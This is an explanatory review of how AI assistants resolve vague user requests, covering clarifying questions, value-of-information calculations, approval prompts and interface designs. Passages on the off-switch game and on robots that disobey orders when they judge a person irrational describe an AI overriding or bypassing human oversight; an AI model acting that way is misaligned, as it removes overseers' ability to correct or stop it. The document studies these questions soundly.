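# How people and AI models settle what a request means: clarifying questions, corrections and approvals

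## What a request leaves open, and how it can be settled

People ask AI models in ordinary language for things such as a summary, a picture, a change to a program or a table at a restaurant. These requests nearly always leave out details, which the user and the model have to settle before they reach a result the user accepts. The model may guess, ask, or propose something and wait for a correction. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and machine learning study this process, and much of their work centers on user intent, which is the result the user wants, including details the user has not stated or has not yet decided.

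Suppose a person types "book dinner for six on Friday" to an agent, an AI model that can take actions with tools, in this case searching restaurants, making reservations and sending messages. The request specifies a meal, a number of people and a day, though even the day is ambiguous if the host types it on a Thursday night. It leaves open the restaurant, the hour, the price, the part of town, whether the kitchen can feed a guest with coeliac disease, whether there is a deposit, and which table the party sits at. Nobody wants to write all that down. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, make the same point about images, writing that a prompt that fixed every object, shadow and texture might have to grow to the scale of the pixels. Requests are useful because they leave details out, but they cause problems when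 they leave out the wrong ones.

### Three kinds of missing detail

The dinner request has different kinds of gaps. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of interface designs, names these kinds.

A detail is underconstrained when any reasonable choice will do. The host, for example, does not care whether the table is round or square. A detail is underexpressed when the user has an answer in mind but has not said it. The host knows that one guest cannot eat gluten but left this out of the six-word request. A detail is indeterminate when the user has not decided but is not indifferent. The host has no cuisine in mind but would form a preference while looking through a list of restaurants, ruling out the steakhouse and taking an interest in the Georgian place.

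Underexpressed and indeterminate details make a request underspecified, meaning it fits several outcomes and the user cares which one they get. If every gap is underconstrained, the assistant can proceed without asking, and any question wastes the user's time.

The wording of a request does not show what kind of gap it has. Hosts who type the same six words may leave out the cuisine for different reasons. It is underconstrained for a host who eats anything, underexpressed for one whose mother has asked for Thai, and indeterminate for one who has not thought about it yet. The assistant therefore has to guess the kind of gap as well as the missing detail, and a response that suits one kind can work badly for another. Asking "Which cuisine?" gets a quick and useful answer from the host whose mother wants Thai, but the undecided host may make up an answer, which the assistant will then treat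 as a requirement.

### Default, question, alternatives or plan

The assistant could fill every gap itself and then report that it has booked an Italian restaurant two streets away for half past seven. The user has almost nothing to do up front, but afterwards has to read the confirmation, notice what is wrong and say so. That is the right arrangement for the shape of the table. It fails for the guest with coeliac disease, because a booking at a restaurant that cannot feed her looks just like a booking at one that can. Ram and colleagues observe the same problem with inferred intent in general, where a wrong inference looks like a right one unless the system checks with the user. How well this approach works also depends heavily on whether the user can still undo the result. Iterative refinement, which means reaching the wanted result through successive outputs and corrections, works well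 enough for a draft invitation but poorly for a non-refundable deposit.

The assistant could also ask a clarifying question, which is a question meant to find out what the user wants before the model answers or acts. Asking "does anyone have dietary requirements?" would reveal the gluten problem for the effort of one typed line. But the user has to pay attention at that moment and be able to put the answer into words. Asking goes wrong when the user doesn't care, doesn't know yet, or has put the phone away and finds an hour later that the assistant is still waiting and the good tables have gone. An assistant could also keep asking questions indefinitely. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a user who wants a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating, or even what wood the table is made of, which may seem irrelevant but would matter if the picture were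 for a furniture catalogue. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on its value of information, the expected improvement in the outcome from learning the answer before acting.

Showing three restaurants with photographs, prices and free times suits the undecided host much better, since most people find it easier to recognise a good option than to describe one. The user does have to read and compare the options, though, and a plain menu gives a host who knows what they want no way to say "none of these" if the right place is missing. The options can also shape the preference they were supposed to reveal. An undecided host who is shown three Italian restaurants might choose the best of them and leave content, and nobody would learn that they would have preferred a Georgian one.

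Finally, the assistant could write out what it is about to do: reserve a table for six at a named restaurant at eight on Friday, put down a deposit of $120, then message the other five. In plan review, the user reads, edits, approves or rejects such a plan before work starts. With an approval prompt, the agent asks the user to allow or refuse a single action, such as paying the deposit, before taking it. Both let the user see the assistant's assumptions before any money is spent. Both also require the user to read carefully and, which is harder, to notice what is missing, such as any mention of gluten.

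A good human assistant would presumably mix all of these, picking the table without comment, asking about diet, suggesting a few places and checking before paying. The hard part is knowing when to use each one.

### The gulfs between a wish and a result

Designers had terms for part of this problem long before people could type requests to a computer in ordinary language. *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 1988) describes two gulfs that people face when they use a device. In the gulf of execution, they try to figure out how it operates, and in the gulf of evaluation, they try to figure out what happened. Norman gives the example of a landlady who could not open the drawer of an old filing cabinet. The handle and catch showed her what to do when the drawer worked. Once it jammed, nothing suggested what else to try, and when Norman twisted and pulled at it, nothing indicated whether he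 was getting any closer. Visible cues and constraints help with the gulf of execution, feedback helps with the gulf of evaluation, and a sound idea of how the device works helps with both.

An earlier paper, *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985), set out the same two gulfs and contrasted two styles of interface. In one, the user holds a conversation with the system about things that aren't shown. In the other, the screen shows those things and the user acts on them directly. A restaurant's booking page, with its grid of dates and times, belongs to the second style. The host can't forget to give a time, because nothing happens until they click on one, whereas in a chat they can forget almost any detail.

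Chat does seem to do away with the gulf of execution, since the user just says what they want. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, agree that language models narrow it. But they argue that this exposes a difficulty which earlier design work mostly took for granted, namely forming a clear intention in the first place. Their gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with them. It has three parts:

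- **What to ask for.** The host has to turn "a nice evening" into a task, perhaps without knowing whether the assistant can phone a restaurant that takes no online bookings.
- **How to say it.** "Somewhere nice" might mean quiet or might mean expensive, and slight changes of wording can lead a model to quite different results.
- **What to expect back.** A host who spent half an hour choosing a restaurant knows why the runner-up lost. A host who simply receives a booking has no such yardstick, and would struggle to say whether the assistant could have done better.

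The last of these differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which better feedback narrows. No amount of detail in the confirmation, such as a menu, a map or photographs, helps a host who has never worked out what the evening is for. Subramonyam and colleagues expect people in this position to rely too heavily on the model and not to compare the result with their own goals.

They are also wary of relying on iteration. Rereading and rewording take time, and people tend to fixate on the first solution they see, refining it instead of looking for a better one. For example, a host who is offered an Italian restaurant at half past seven asks for eight o'clock instead of considering other restaurants. Thinking harder before writing the prompt avoids some of this, but the effort may not be worthwhile if the host only needs an adequate dinner.

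This is all theory, based on older research into how people write, plan and solve problems and on an analysis of three existing interfaces. It does not measure how often users encounter the gulf. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the trouble with wording has probably shrunk. The other difficulties depend less on the model, because even a model that understands language better cannot identify a preference the user has not formed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as an unsolved problem, and calls for interfaces that make models easier to steer and models that understand their users better.

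### Grounding

The gulfs describe one person using a machine, whereas Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, start from two people talking. They observe that saying a sentence is not enough to communicate it. In one of their recorded exchanges, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "Have a car?", he says "Yeah," and she answers no. Alan has not managed to ask his question until this exchange is complete. Grounding is the work two parties do to establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on.

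In each contribution, one person presents something, then the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Barbara's puzzled echo is negative evidence. Positive evidence may be an "uh huh", unbroken attention, or a next remark that makes sense as a reply. Clark and Brennan hold that people look for positive evidence rather than just taking the absence of complaint as a yes.

People want more evidence that they have been understood when more is at stake. The standard is understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because a nearly correct number is useless. For a dinner booking with free cancellation, "Friday, six people, got it" is enough, but if $120 is at stake, somebody should read back the date.

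People also try to minimise the combined effort of reaching an understanding, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why speakers often say things that are plainly inadequate. Someone might say "that place by the river, with the lamps?" because composing a perfect description would take longer than letting the other person supply the name. On this view, "book dinner for six on Friday" is a sensible way to begin a request when the speaker expects the other party to ask for whatever else is needed.

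The time and effort needed to communicate depend on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eleven "costs", including formulating a message, producing it, reading it, waiting, making mistakes and repairing them. Asking "which Friday?" takes almost no effort face to face but adds days by letter, so people put more into each letter. A chat with an AI model fits this scheme poorly, because typing and reading still take effort for the user, while the model produces a page of text with no effort that anyone needs to spare it. Most of the effort is therefore the user's, and an assistant that writes five paragraphs of options to avoid one short question saves nothing. Mistakes also take more work to repair when the assistant can act for the user. If it has already messaged five guests with the wrong Friday, correcting the mistake takes five more messages.

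A designer also can't assume that grounding will happen just because the medium is a conversation. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), Zeng, Li, Brennan and colleagues had pairs match pictures of twelve baskets by text chat over four rounds. The baskets had no obvious names, so one partner had to describe them for the other to identify. In the 32 human pairs, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points a round while the conversation shrank by about 75 words a round, as the partners settled on short names. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets and a person matched them, accuracy fell by about 15 points a round. With the roles reversed, it stayed roughly flat. The researchers set the model's reasoning to "none" to keep its replies quick, and stronger models have come out since, so the size of the shortfall is probably out of date.

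A second experiment fits less well with the idea that partners work as hard as the task requires. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people and AI models worked together with or without a shared view of the task. The researchers expected pairs without the shared view to compensate with more clarifications and repairs, but these pairs made fewer, and the number fell further over time. The chat logs suggest that one reason is that the AI often failed to clarify even when asked, so people may have saved effort by no longer asking.

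Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, had already applied the theory to machines. In her example, a man called Don tries to copy two reports into a directory named "public" for his supervisor, but he has forgotten to create the directory. The computer writes the first report to a file named "public" and then overwrites it with the second. Both commands are legal, so software that reports only failures gives no warning. Don needs positive evidence of how the computer interpreted his command. The prompt "Overwrite file: public?" would have provided it, since it shows that "public" is a file and that its contents are about to be replaced.

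A confirmation only helps if Don reads it. Brennan acknowledges that he might say "yes" automatically, and notes that people find ways around confirmations they consider unnecessary. She therefore recommends that a system ask for confirmation only before a risky step. Otherwise, it should adjust its feedback to how serious a misunderstanding would likely be and how well the exchange has gone so far. For example, it should repeat commands back to the user after recent trouble and stop once things run smoothly. Users also need easy ways to object, such as "huh?", "no, I meant" and "never mind". A dinner assistant designed this way would search without comment, mention in passing that it took Friday to mean the 11th, and ask for confirmation before paying the deposit.

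The design is sensible, but we can't tell from Brennan's chapter or the theory behind it how much it would help. We don't know whether an assistant's questions lead to better dinners or just longer conversations, or which response works best for which kind of gap. Any gain also has to be weighed against the extra time, typing and interruptions, most of which fall on the user. As Don's automatic "yes" suggests, a system could settle intent well on average even though its users have stopped judging the results. Accepting unchanged means using an output as given without asking for any correction. It leaves the same record in a log whether the host was delighted with the restaurant or never looked at the suggestion.

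## Theory: when to ask and when to seek approval

Designers can treat the choice between asking, acting and leaving the user alone as a calculation. Horvitz (1999) argued for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, when researchers disagreed about whether people needed better controls or automated helpers. He wanted to combine the two in mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the program can take the next step.

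Horvitz lists twelve principles for such interfaces, several of which concern when the program should step in. It should estimate how likely it is that the user has a particular goal, weigh the benefit of helping against the disruption, and consider what the user is attending to. It should use dialogue to resolve important doubts, but take into account that needless questions bother the user. Others aim to limit the damage from a wrong guess. Users should be able to start, stop and correct the service easily, and when the user's goal is uncertain, the program should do less but do it correctly.

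His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program that offered to make calendar appointments. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it could not work out the day, it displayed the likeliest week and left the rest to the user. In one mode, an animated character asked the question, and if the user was too busy to reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

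### Act, ask or do nothing

The first choice is between acting and doing nothing. Let p be the probability that the user wants an appointment. If they do, making one brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing. If they don't, the unwanted window does harm H. Acting is better on average when pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p > H / (B + H). Horvitz calls this break-even probability p*.

The right threshold, p*, varies with the occasion. Suppose the effort saved by a wanted appointment is worth 1 and the harm from an unwanted window is 3. Then p* is 3/4, and LookOut should act only if the probability that the user wants the appointment is above 75%. If the user is deep in other work, the harm might be 9, which raises p* to 90%. If the user is in a hurry, so that the help is worth 3 and the harm is still 3, p* drops to 50%.

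Asking first helps less than acting when the user wants the appointment, because they have to answer, but it does less harm when they don't. If asking is worth 0.5 when the user wants the appointment and −0.5 when they don't, LookOut should do nothing when p, the probability that they want it, is below 50%, ask when p is between 50% and about 83%, and act when p is higher.

The program doesn't have to compute any of this on the spot. Horvitz let users set the two thresholds directly, though in doing so they implicitly judge how bad interruptions and mistakes are. He also found that the best moment to offer help depended on the length of the message, since people wanted time to read it first.

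### The value of a question

LookOut had only one thing to ask about. An assistant told to "book dinner for six on Friday" has dozens, and needs a way to compare them. Value of information provides one. The idea is much older than language models: *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Pranav M R and colleagues, who also train a model to ask questions that score well on an approximation of this value, give a formula that in slightly simpler notation reads:

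V(a | h) = E[max E(U | h, answer)] − max E(U | h)

Here a is the question the assistant is considering and h is the conversation so far. U is utility, a number for how good the result is for this user. E means the expected value, an average that weights each possibility by its probability, and max means taking the best available option.

The term after the minus sign is the value of acting now, which is the highest expected utility of any action the assistant could take, given the conversation so far. The term before the minus sign is the value of acting after an answer. Each possible answer would change the assistant's estimates and perhaps its choice, so it works out the best option for each one. The outer E averages over the answers because the assistant can't know in advance which one will come.

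The formula leaves out the user's effort. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty from each question's value. Their agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts.

The host types the dinner request on a Thursday night. "Friday" means tomorrow with probability 0.7, but it might mean Friday of next week. A booking for the right day has a value of 10, and one for the wrong day has a value of 2. Asking a question subtracts 1 from that value.

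- **Guess.** Booking for tomorrow yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. Booking for next week yields only 4.4, so 7.6 is the best the assistant can do without asking.
- **Ask.** Whatever the host answers, the assistant can then book the right day, worth 10. The question is worth 10 − 7.6 = 2.4. After subtracting its cost, asking yields 9.

Asking is better by 1.4. If the restaurant allows free changes, however, a wrong booking is still worth 8 after the host fixes it. Guessing then yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so the assistant should book without asking.

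Setting the two values equal gives the general rule. If a right result is worth R, a wrong one is worth W and asking a question subtracts c, asking is better when c is less than (1 − p)(R − W), which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the value it would lose. Equivalently, the assistant should ask when p is below 1 − c / (R − W). With the original numbers, this threshold is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. When the mistake is easy to fix, the threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. Asking is then never better, because the likelier of two readings always has a probability of at least 50%.

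This is why Dong and colleagues object to agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. In one of their tests, the agent plays two guessing games with the same penalty per question. Identifying an animal is worth 1 and diagnosing a disease is worth 10. If the penalty is 0.05 and one question would settle the answer, the agent should stop asking at 95% confidence for the animal but at 99.5% for the disease.

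Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did badly in one game when the penalty for asking was high. With a penalty of 0.2 per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An exact calculation would not have chosen questions that were expected to lower the score, so the fault presumably lies in the model's estimates of its own uncertainty, which were noticeably worse for diseases than for animals. The experiments used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may estimate their uncertainty better.

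### Answers that are wrong or change nothing

The host may misread the question or tap the wrong button. Suppose the answer is correct with probability r, whichever Friday the host meant. If r is 0.7 or less, the answer is no better than the assistant's own guess and should never change it, so the question is worth nothing. If r is higher, the assistant should follow the answer, which yields an expected 10r + 2(1 − r) before subtracting 1 for asking. The question is then worth 8(r − 0.7), which exceeds 1 only if r is above 0.825. Asking is therefore better than guessing when r is 0.9 (8.2 versus 7.6), but worse when r is 0.8 (7.4 versus 7.6).

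Even a truthful answer is worthless if it wouldn't change what the assistant does. If the assistant would reserve the same table whatever shape the host asked for, it gains nothing by asking about the shape, however uncertain it is. Value of information therefore differs from a common alternative, which is to ask whatever reduces uncertainty most.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. With a small Llama model, the agent that asked questions based on their value of information reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The agent that tried to reduce uncertainty asked up to 9 and stayed below 0.54. The scores were close, but the second agent gave the user many more questions to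 answer.

They also let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. Acting then provides information too, because a correction reveals what the user meant. Their agent asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, so the combined number of questions and corrections fell, while it rose with the other methods. Generic reasoning did not replace the calculation. When the researchers let GPT-5.4-mini reason more, it asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra effort to refine its answer.

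Relying on corrections is only safe if the user notices the mistake. For the host with free changes, a wrong booking is worth 8 if the host spots it, but only 2 if the host misses it and turns up on the wrong night. A host who catches half of these mistakes gets an average of 5 from a wrong booking, which lowers the value of guessing from 9.4 to 8.5, less than the 9 from asking. Guessing is better only if the host catches more than about 78% of the mistakes. A host can fairly easily spot a wrong date in a confirmation, but can't so easily tell from it that the kitchen can't cater for a guest with coeliac disease.

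### Approval and the off switch

An approval prompt is also a question, with "go ahead" and "stop" as the possible answers. The standard model of approval prompts comes from research on whether a machine would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

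Suppose the dinner assistant is about to pay a large non-refundable deposit. Paying is worth +10 if the booking is right (probability 0.8) and −30 if it is wrong (probability 0.2). Doing nothing is worth 0.

Paying at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If a host with perfect judgement can veto the payment, only the good payments go through, which yields 0.8 × 10 = 8. The veto is worth 6, the expected loss it prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human has perfect judgement, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad. They point out that this is the same result as the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

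Real hosts miss some bad payments. If the host lets a bad payment through with probability e, waiting yields 8 − 6e, minus the value of the host's attention. Before subtracting attention, a host who catches half the bad payments gets 5. One who approves everything gets 2, the same as with no prompt, so the prompt only wastes attention. The host may also refuse good payments, and every 10% of good payments refused lowers the yield by another 0.8. The size of e for people approving an agent's actions has to be measured.

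The value of e probably isn't constant either. A host who has already approved the restaurant search, the map lookup and the draft message may approve the deposit as automatically as Don did. If e rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as a result, the value of the deposit prompt falls from 7.4 to 5, which supports Brennan's advice to confirm only the risky steps.

Uncertainty does essential work in this model. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting, and if the human sometimes makes mistakes, it expects to lose by it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. When the robot's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is:

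σ² × (how strongly the human's approval tracks the action's value) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot)

A robot has more reason to wait for a human's decision when it is less sure whether an action is good and when the human is a better judge of it. When the case is clear-cut or the human's judgment is erratic, the robot has more reason to go ahead without waiting, or to drop the action if it looks bad. A designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to pick out a sensible action to propose.

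*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the model by having the robot learn the human's preferences from examples of their choices. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate of those preferences never deferred. The paper also adds a penalty for communicating, and a robot with no uncertainty then never defers even to a perfectly rational human, since asking incurs the penalty and tells it nothing new.

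### Approvers who know less than the agent

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and get a different result. In their example, a person wants to delete some files on a computer that runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only the person knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

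| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks "Run the code?" without saying which code it means. A person on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and refuses. A person on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and approves. The average payoff over the four cases is 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that code at worst fails harmlessly, and asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer. So an assistant whose goals exactly match the user's may do best by sometimes skipping approval, even when the user is perfectly rational.

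This is a reason to make prompts more informative, and perhaps also to use fewer of them. If the assistant included the code's version in the request, the person could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave the decision to the person without loss. Partial improvements are less dependable. In some of their examples, giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less often. A deposit prompt that includes the price but no information about the kitchen leaves the host in much the same position as the person deleting files.

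### Costs and honest answers

All these calculations need a figure for the burden of asking, and nobody has a good one. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and describe this as a first approximation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the penalty on length and apply none to messages within a word limit. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds penalties for questions that are hard to read or unlikely to be useful. Timing also matters, because asking which Friday the user meant takes the same effort before or after the guests are messaged, but the answer can change less afterwards.

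A rough estimate of the burden of asking is often enough. In the dinner example, the question is worth asking if that burden is below 2.4, so an estimate of 1 leads to the right decision even if the true figure is 2. In long tasks, however, dozens of questions can each look worthwhile on their own but together make the user give up halfway. Most practical methods also evaluate only one question ahead, so they can undervalue a question such as "Is this a special occasion?", which settles little by itself but affects what to ask next.

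The calculations also assume that users answer honestly. Benavoli and colleagues show that answering honestly is best for the user when the assistant's only aim is to serve them, at least if the user doesn't make random slips. But some assistants have other aims, and a host who suspects that their assistant earns a commission on expensive restaurants has a reason to understate the budget.

### Users who make mistakes

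People who answer questions and approve actions are boundedly rational: they have limited time, attention and knowledge. An assistant might therefore do better by trusting its own estimate of what they want. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot which infers a person's preferences from their orders and acts on that estimate does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and can do better if the person is not perfectly rational.

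The proof assumes the robot has a correct model of the person, which Milli and colleagues consider almost certainly false in practice. When they left features the person cared about out of the robot's model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. For example, an assistant that judges restaurants only by price, distance and reviews would treat a host's insistence on a mediocre place with a gluten-free kitchen as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

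That seems right for an explicit instruction or a veto. It helps less with approvals, where the usual worry is that someone will approve carelessly. An agent that has reason to think a payment is wrong shouldn't treat a quick approval as proof that the payment is right, and could reasonably point out the problem and ask again.

### Preferences that do not exist yet

Users may also have no answer to give. *DimSteer* (2026) summarises the psychologist Slovic's view that people often form their preferences on the spot, influenced by the options in front of them. This is a more serious objection than carelessness, because the formula assumes the user already has what U stands for.

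Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, accept the objection and try to repair the approach. They divide a product's features into three groups, borrowed from economics. People can state a preference about some features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they can judge others, such as neckline style, and they need an explanation before they can judge a third group, such as the choice between two similar fabrics. An assistant should therefore choose between asking, showing and explaining, depending on the feature and the person.

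They tried this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each saw questions about ten features and could answer or ask for help. Nobody answered all ten directly. People went on to state a preference after 85% of their requests for examples and 75% of their requests for explanations. This is decent evidence that questions alone are not enough, but weaker evidence that the help worked, because any written preference counted as a success and nobody checked whether people stuck to it or would have liked the sweater.

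The repair also keeps more of the old assumption than it first appears to. In the formal model, the shopper has a particular item in mind from the start and gradually becomes aware of what makes it right. Preferences, once formed, never change. The shopper is therefore discovering a preference rather than making one up, and the value-of-information formula handles discovery well. Showing three restaurants is another way to get information, with its own expected benefit and drawbacks.

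Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that a question can't have negative value, leaving aside the burden of asking it, but only if it changes the assistant's information and not the value of each action. The proof therefore doesn't apply when asking changes what the user wants. Suppose an undecided host would have given a dinner at the assistant's own choice, a Georgian restaurant, a value of 8. The assistant instead asks which cuisine to book, and the host says "Italian" because it comes to mind first, then looks forward to it. The Italian dinner is now worth 7 to the host, and the Georgian one would be a disappointment worth 6. The host ends up 1 worse off than if the assistant hadn't asked, even if answering took no effort.

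In simple cases, the assistant could predict such effects and take them into account, but it would still need to decide which preferences to count. It can't rely on what the host wanted beforehand, because the host had no cuisine in mind. If it goes by how pleased the host is afterwards, it gets credit for lowering expectations as well as for finding a better restaurant.

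## A review of 198 designs: the ways interfaces settle intent

The theory compares asking with acting, but a designer also has to decide what the user sees and does. A question about cuisine could be a line of text, a row of buttons or three photographs, and some of these formats will help more than others when the host has no cuisine in mind. Ram and colleagues reviewed the interfaces that researchers have built and sorted them by the kind of missing detail each one addresses.

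The reviewers searched the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing papers, for work published between January 2016 and August 2026 in eleven conferences and journals on human-computer interaction. The search found 1,352 papers. Two of the reviewers independently read the titles and abstracts and rejected the same 977. They read the other 375 in full, rejected 182, and added five relevant papers that the search had missed, for a total of 198.

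The review excluded papers with no concrete system or technique, systems that accept only fixed commands, and systems in which the AI mainly gives feedback or recommendations. It also excluded tasks without an open-ended result, such as monitoring or operating equipment. The remaining systems are mostly tools for creative work such as writing, programming and design. An assistant that reserves a table and pays a deposit would probably not qualify, and the catalogue has no entry for approval prompts.

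The two reviewers first drew up a list of mechanisms from a tenth of the papers. Both then classified the same 50 papers, discussed their differences and classified them again. They divided the other 148 between them, so only one reviewer classified each. They do not report how often they agreed. They also classified the assumptions about users behind each design, because a paper about a system cannot show what its users had in mind. A tool that fills gaps with defaults therefore counts as a tool for underconstrained details, even if half its users care about those details.

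### When any reasonable choice will do

The simplest way to settle details the user left open is to choose a default and let the user edit it. Sonora, for example, lets people build a three-dimensional world of sound by speaking. A user might ask for rain, and the software picks the volume and position, which the user can then change. This goes wrong when the user cares about a detail but doesn't notice the default. The risk is small with sound, since anyone can hear that the rain is too loud, but a bad default in a long contract or a large program might go unnoticed for months.

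Another approach, structural decomposition, shows the user which details were open. In Narrative Motion Blocks, an animator types a description of a movement, and the tool turns the quantities the description left open into sliders, each with a default and a permitted range. The animator can see what there is to decide, but can adjust only what the sliders cover. A slider may also be hard to interpret. In *IntentFlow*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to judge controls that a language model had generated for writing tasks. Several found it hard to tell what a setting meant without a description, such as how formal a 4 was on the "Formality Level" slider.

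With probabilistic revision, the system makes a guess, records its confidence, and updates the guess as it learns more. The review's example is GUM, which Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) describe in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*. Horvitz's earlier system, LookOut, estimated one goal from one email, whereas GUM takes in whatever appears on the user's screen and writes guesses about the person in ordinary sentences. If a wedding invitation appears, GUM might record that the user has an invitation, with a confidence of 1.0, and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4.

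In a test on 18 people's email, the participants rated GUM's statements as 76% accurate overall and 100% accurate where its confidence was highest. That is a good result for a system that can hold back its weaker guesses, but GUM needs time to gather evidence, so it can't do much for a new user's first request. It also needs access to a lot of private material, and Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that some of its statements about people were too candid. Its place in the catalogue is also debatable, because someone who needs a suit for a wedding cares whether they get one, and a system that keeps a running estimate of what a person wants could help with any kind of gap.

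### When the user has an answer but hasn't given it

DiLogics, which automates repetitive work on web pages, is an example of what Ram and colleagues call confirm or correct. When it isn't sure which action the user wants, it proposes one and asks. If the user corrects it, it applies the correction as it repeats the action elsewhere on the page. If the user carelessly approves a wrong action, it repeats that mistake too. Designs of this kind treat each correction as a sign that the system misread the user. But users also make corrections when they have changed their minds, and the system may then revise an inference that was right at the time.

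In closed-set selection, the user recognises the answer among fixed options instead of describing it. VIVID, which helps instructors turn recorded lectures into dialogues, writes four versions, and the instructor picks the one that best fits the teaching purpose they already had. This takes little effort if one of the four fits, but if none does, selection alone doesn't let the instructor supply one that does.

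Sometimes users can show what they want but can't describe it. Gensors lets people set up alerts for things a camera might see, such as a toddler "getting into mischief". A parent would recognize mischief but would struggle to list the criteria, so Gensors accepts example images instead. The parent needs to have such an image, though, and one image can be interpreted in several ways. A photograph of the toddler standing on the kitchen counter might lead to an alert about climbing, or about just being in the kitchen.

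The last mechanism in this group, diagnostic probing, means asking clarifying questions, each depending on the answers so far. The review's example is a system called Automating UI Optimization, which looks for ambiguities in an instruction about an interface and keeps asking until every relevant aspect is clear. Judged by value of information, this can lead to too many questions, since a wrong guess about some of those aspects would be easy to fix.

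### When the user hasn't decided

Questions can also help people work out what they want. CASEbot talks with someone who has a vague question about their health, such as whether coffee is disrupting their sleep, and helps them turn it into a structured experiment on themselves. On the screen this looks much like diagnostic probing, but CASEbot's questions are open-ended, and its designers don't assume that the person already has the answers. The answers build up a record of what the person needs, so an offhand remark near the start could end up being treated as a requirement.

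In candidate generation, the system offers possibilities with little or no guidance. PersonaFlow takes a research topic and simulates experts from several fields. The user keeps the perspectives that seem useful, and feedback from those experts then shapes the project. The result depends heavily on which experts the system simulates first. If they are all economists, the user may never learn that a historian's objection would have interested them more. Ram and colleagues go further and argue that a different set of options would have produced a different intent.

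Interactive exploration spreads the choice over many rounds. ImaginationVellum is a canvas for early visual design, where people sketch and arrange images before they have a fixed concept. It generates new images based on the path of the user's sketch and how close it runs to labels on the canvas, and the user's picks influence the next round. A preference can build up this way without the user having to state it. The user can also fixate on one direction if the first few picks were arbitrary and everything afterwards resembles them. Subramonyam and colleagues warned about this fixation.

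### How long an intent lasts

The review also sorts systems by what happens to an intent after the user expresses it. A momentary intent affects only the current turn. OmniActions, for example, predicts which digital actions a person might want to take on something they see or hear, and doesn't keep the intent for later turns.

Other systems keep the intent but let it lose influence. This can happen when newer material crowds out an early instruction, or when the intent exists only in the work itself. Texterial treats text like clay, so each new change overwrites the shape left by earlier ones. GUM makes statements fade deliberately by giving each one a decay factor. A statement that someone is a PhD student gets 1.0, so it fades slowly, while a statement that they are debugging a memory leak gets 0.6.

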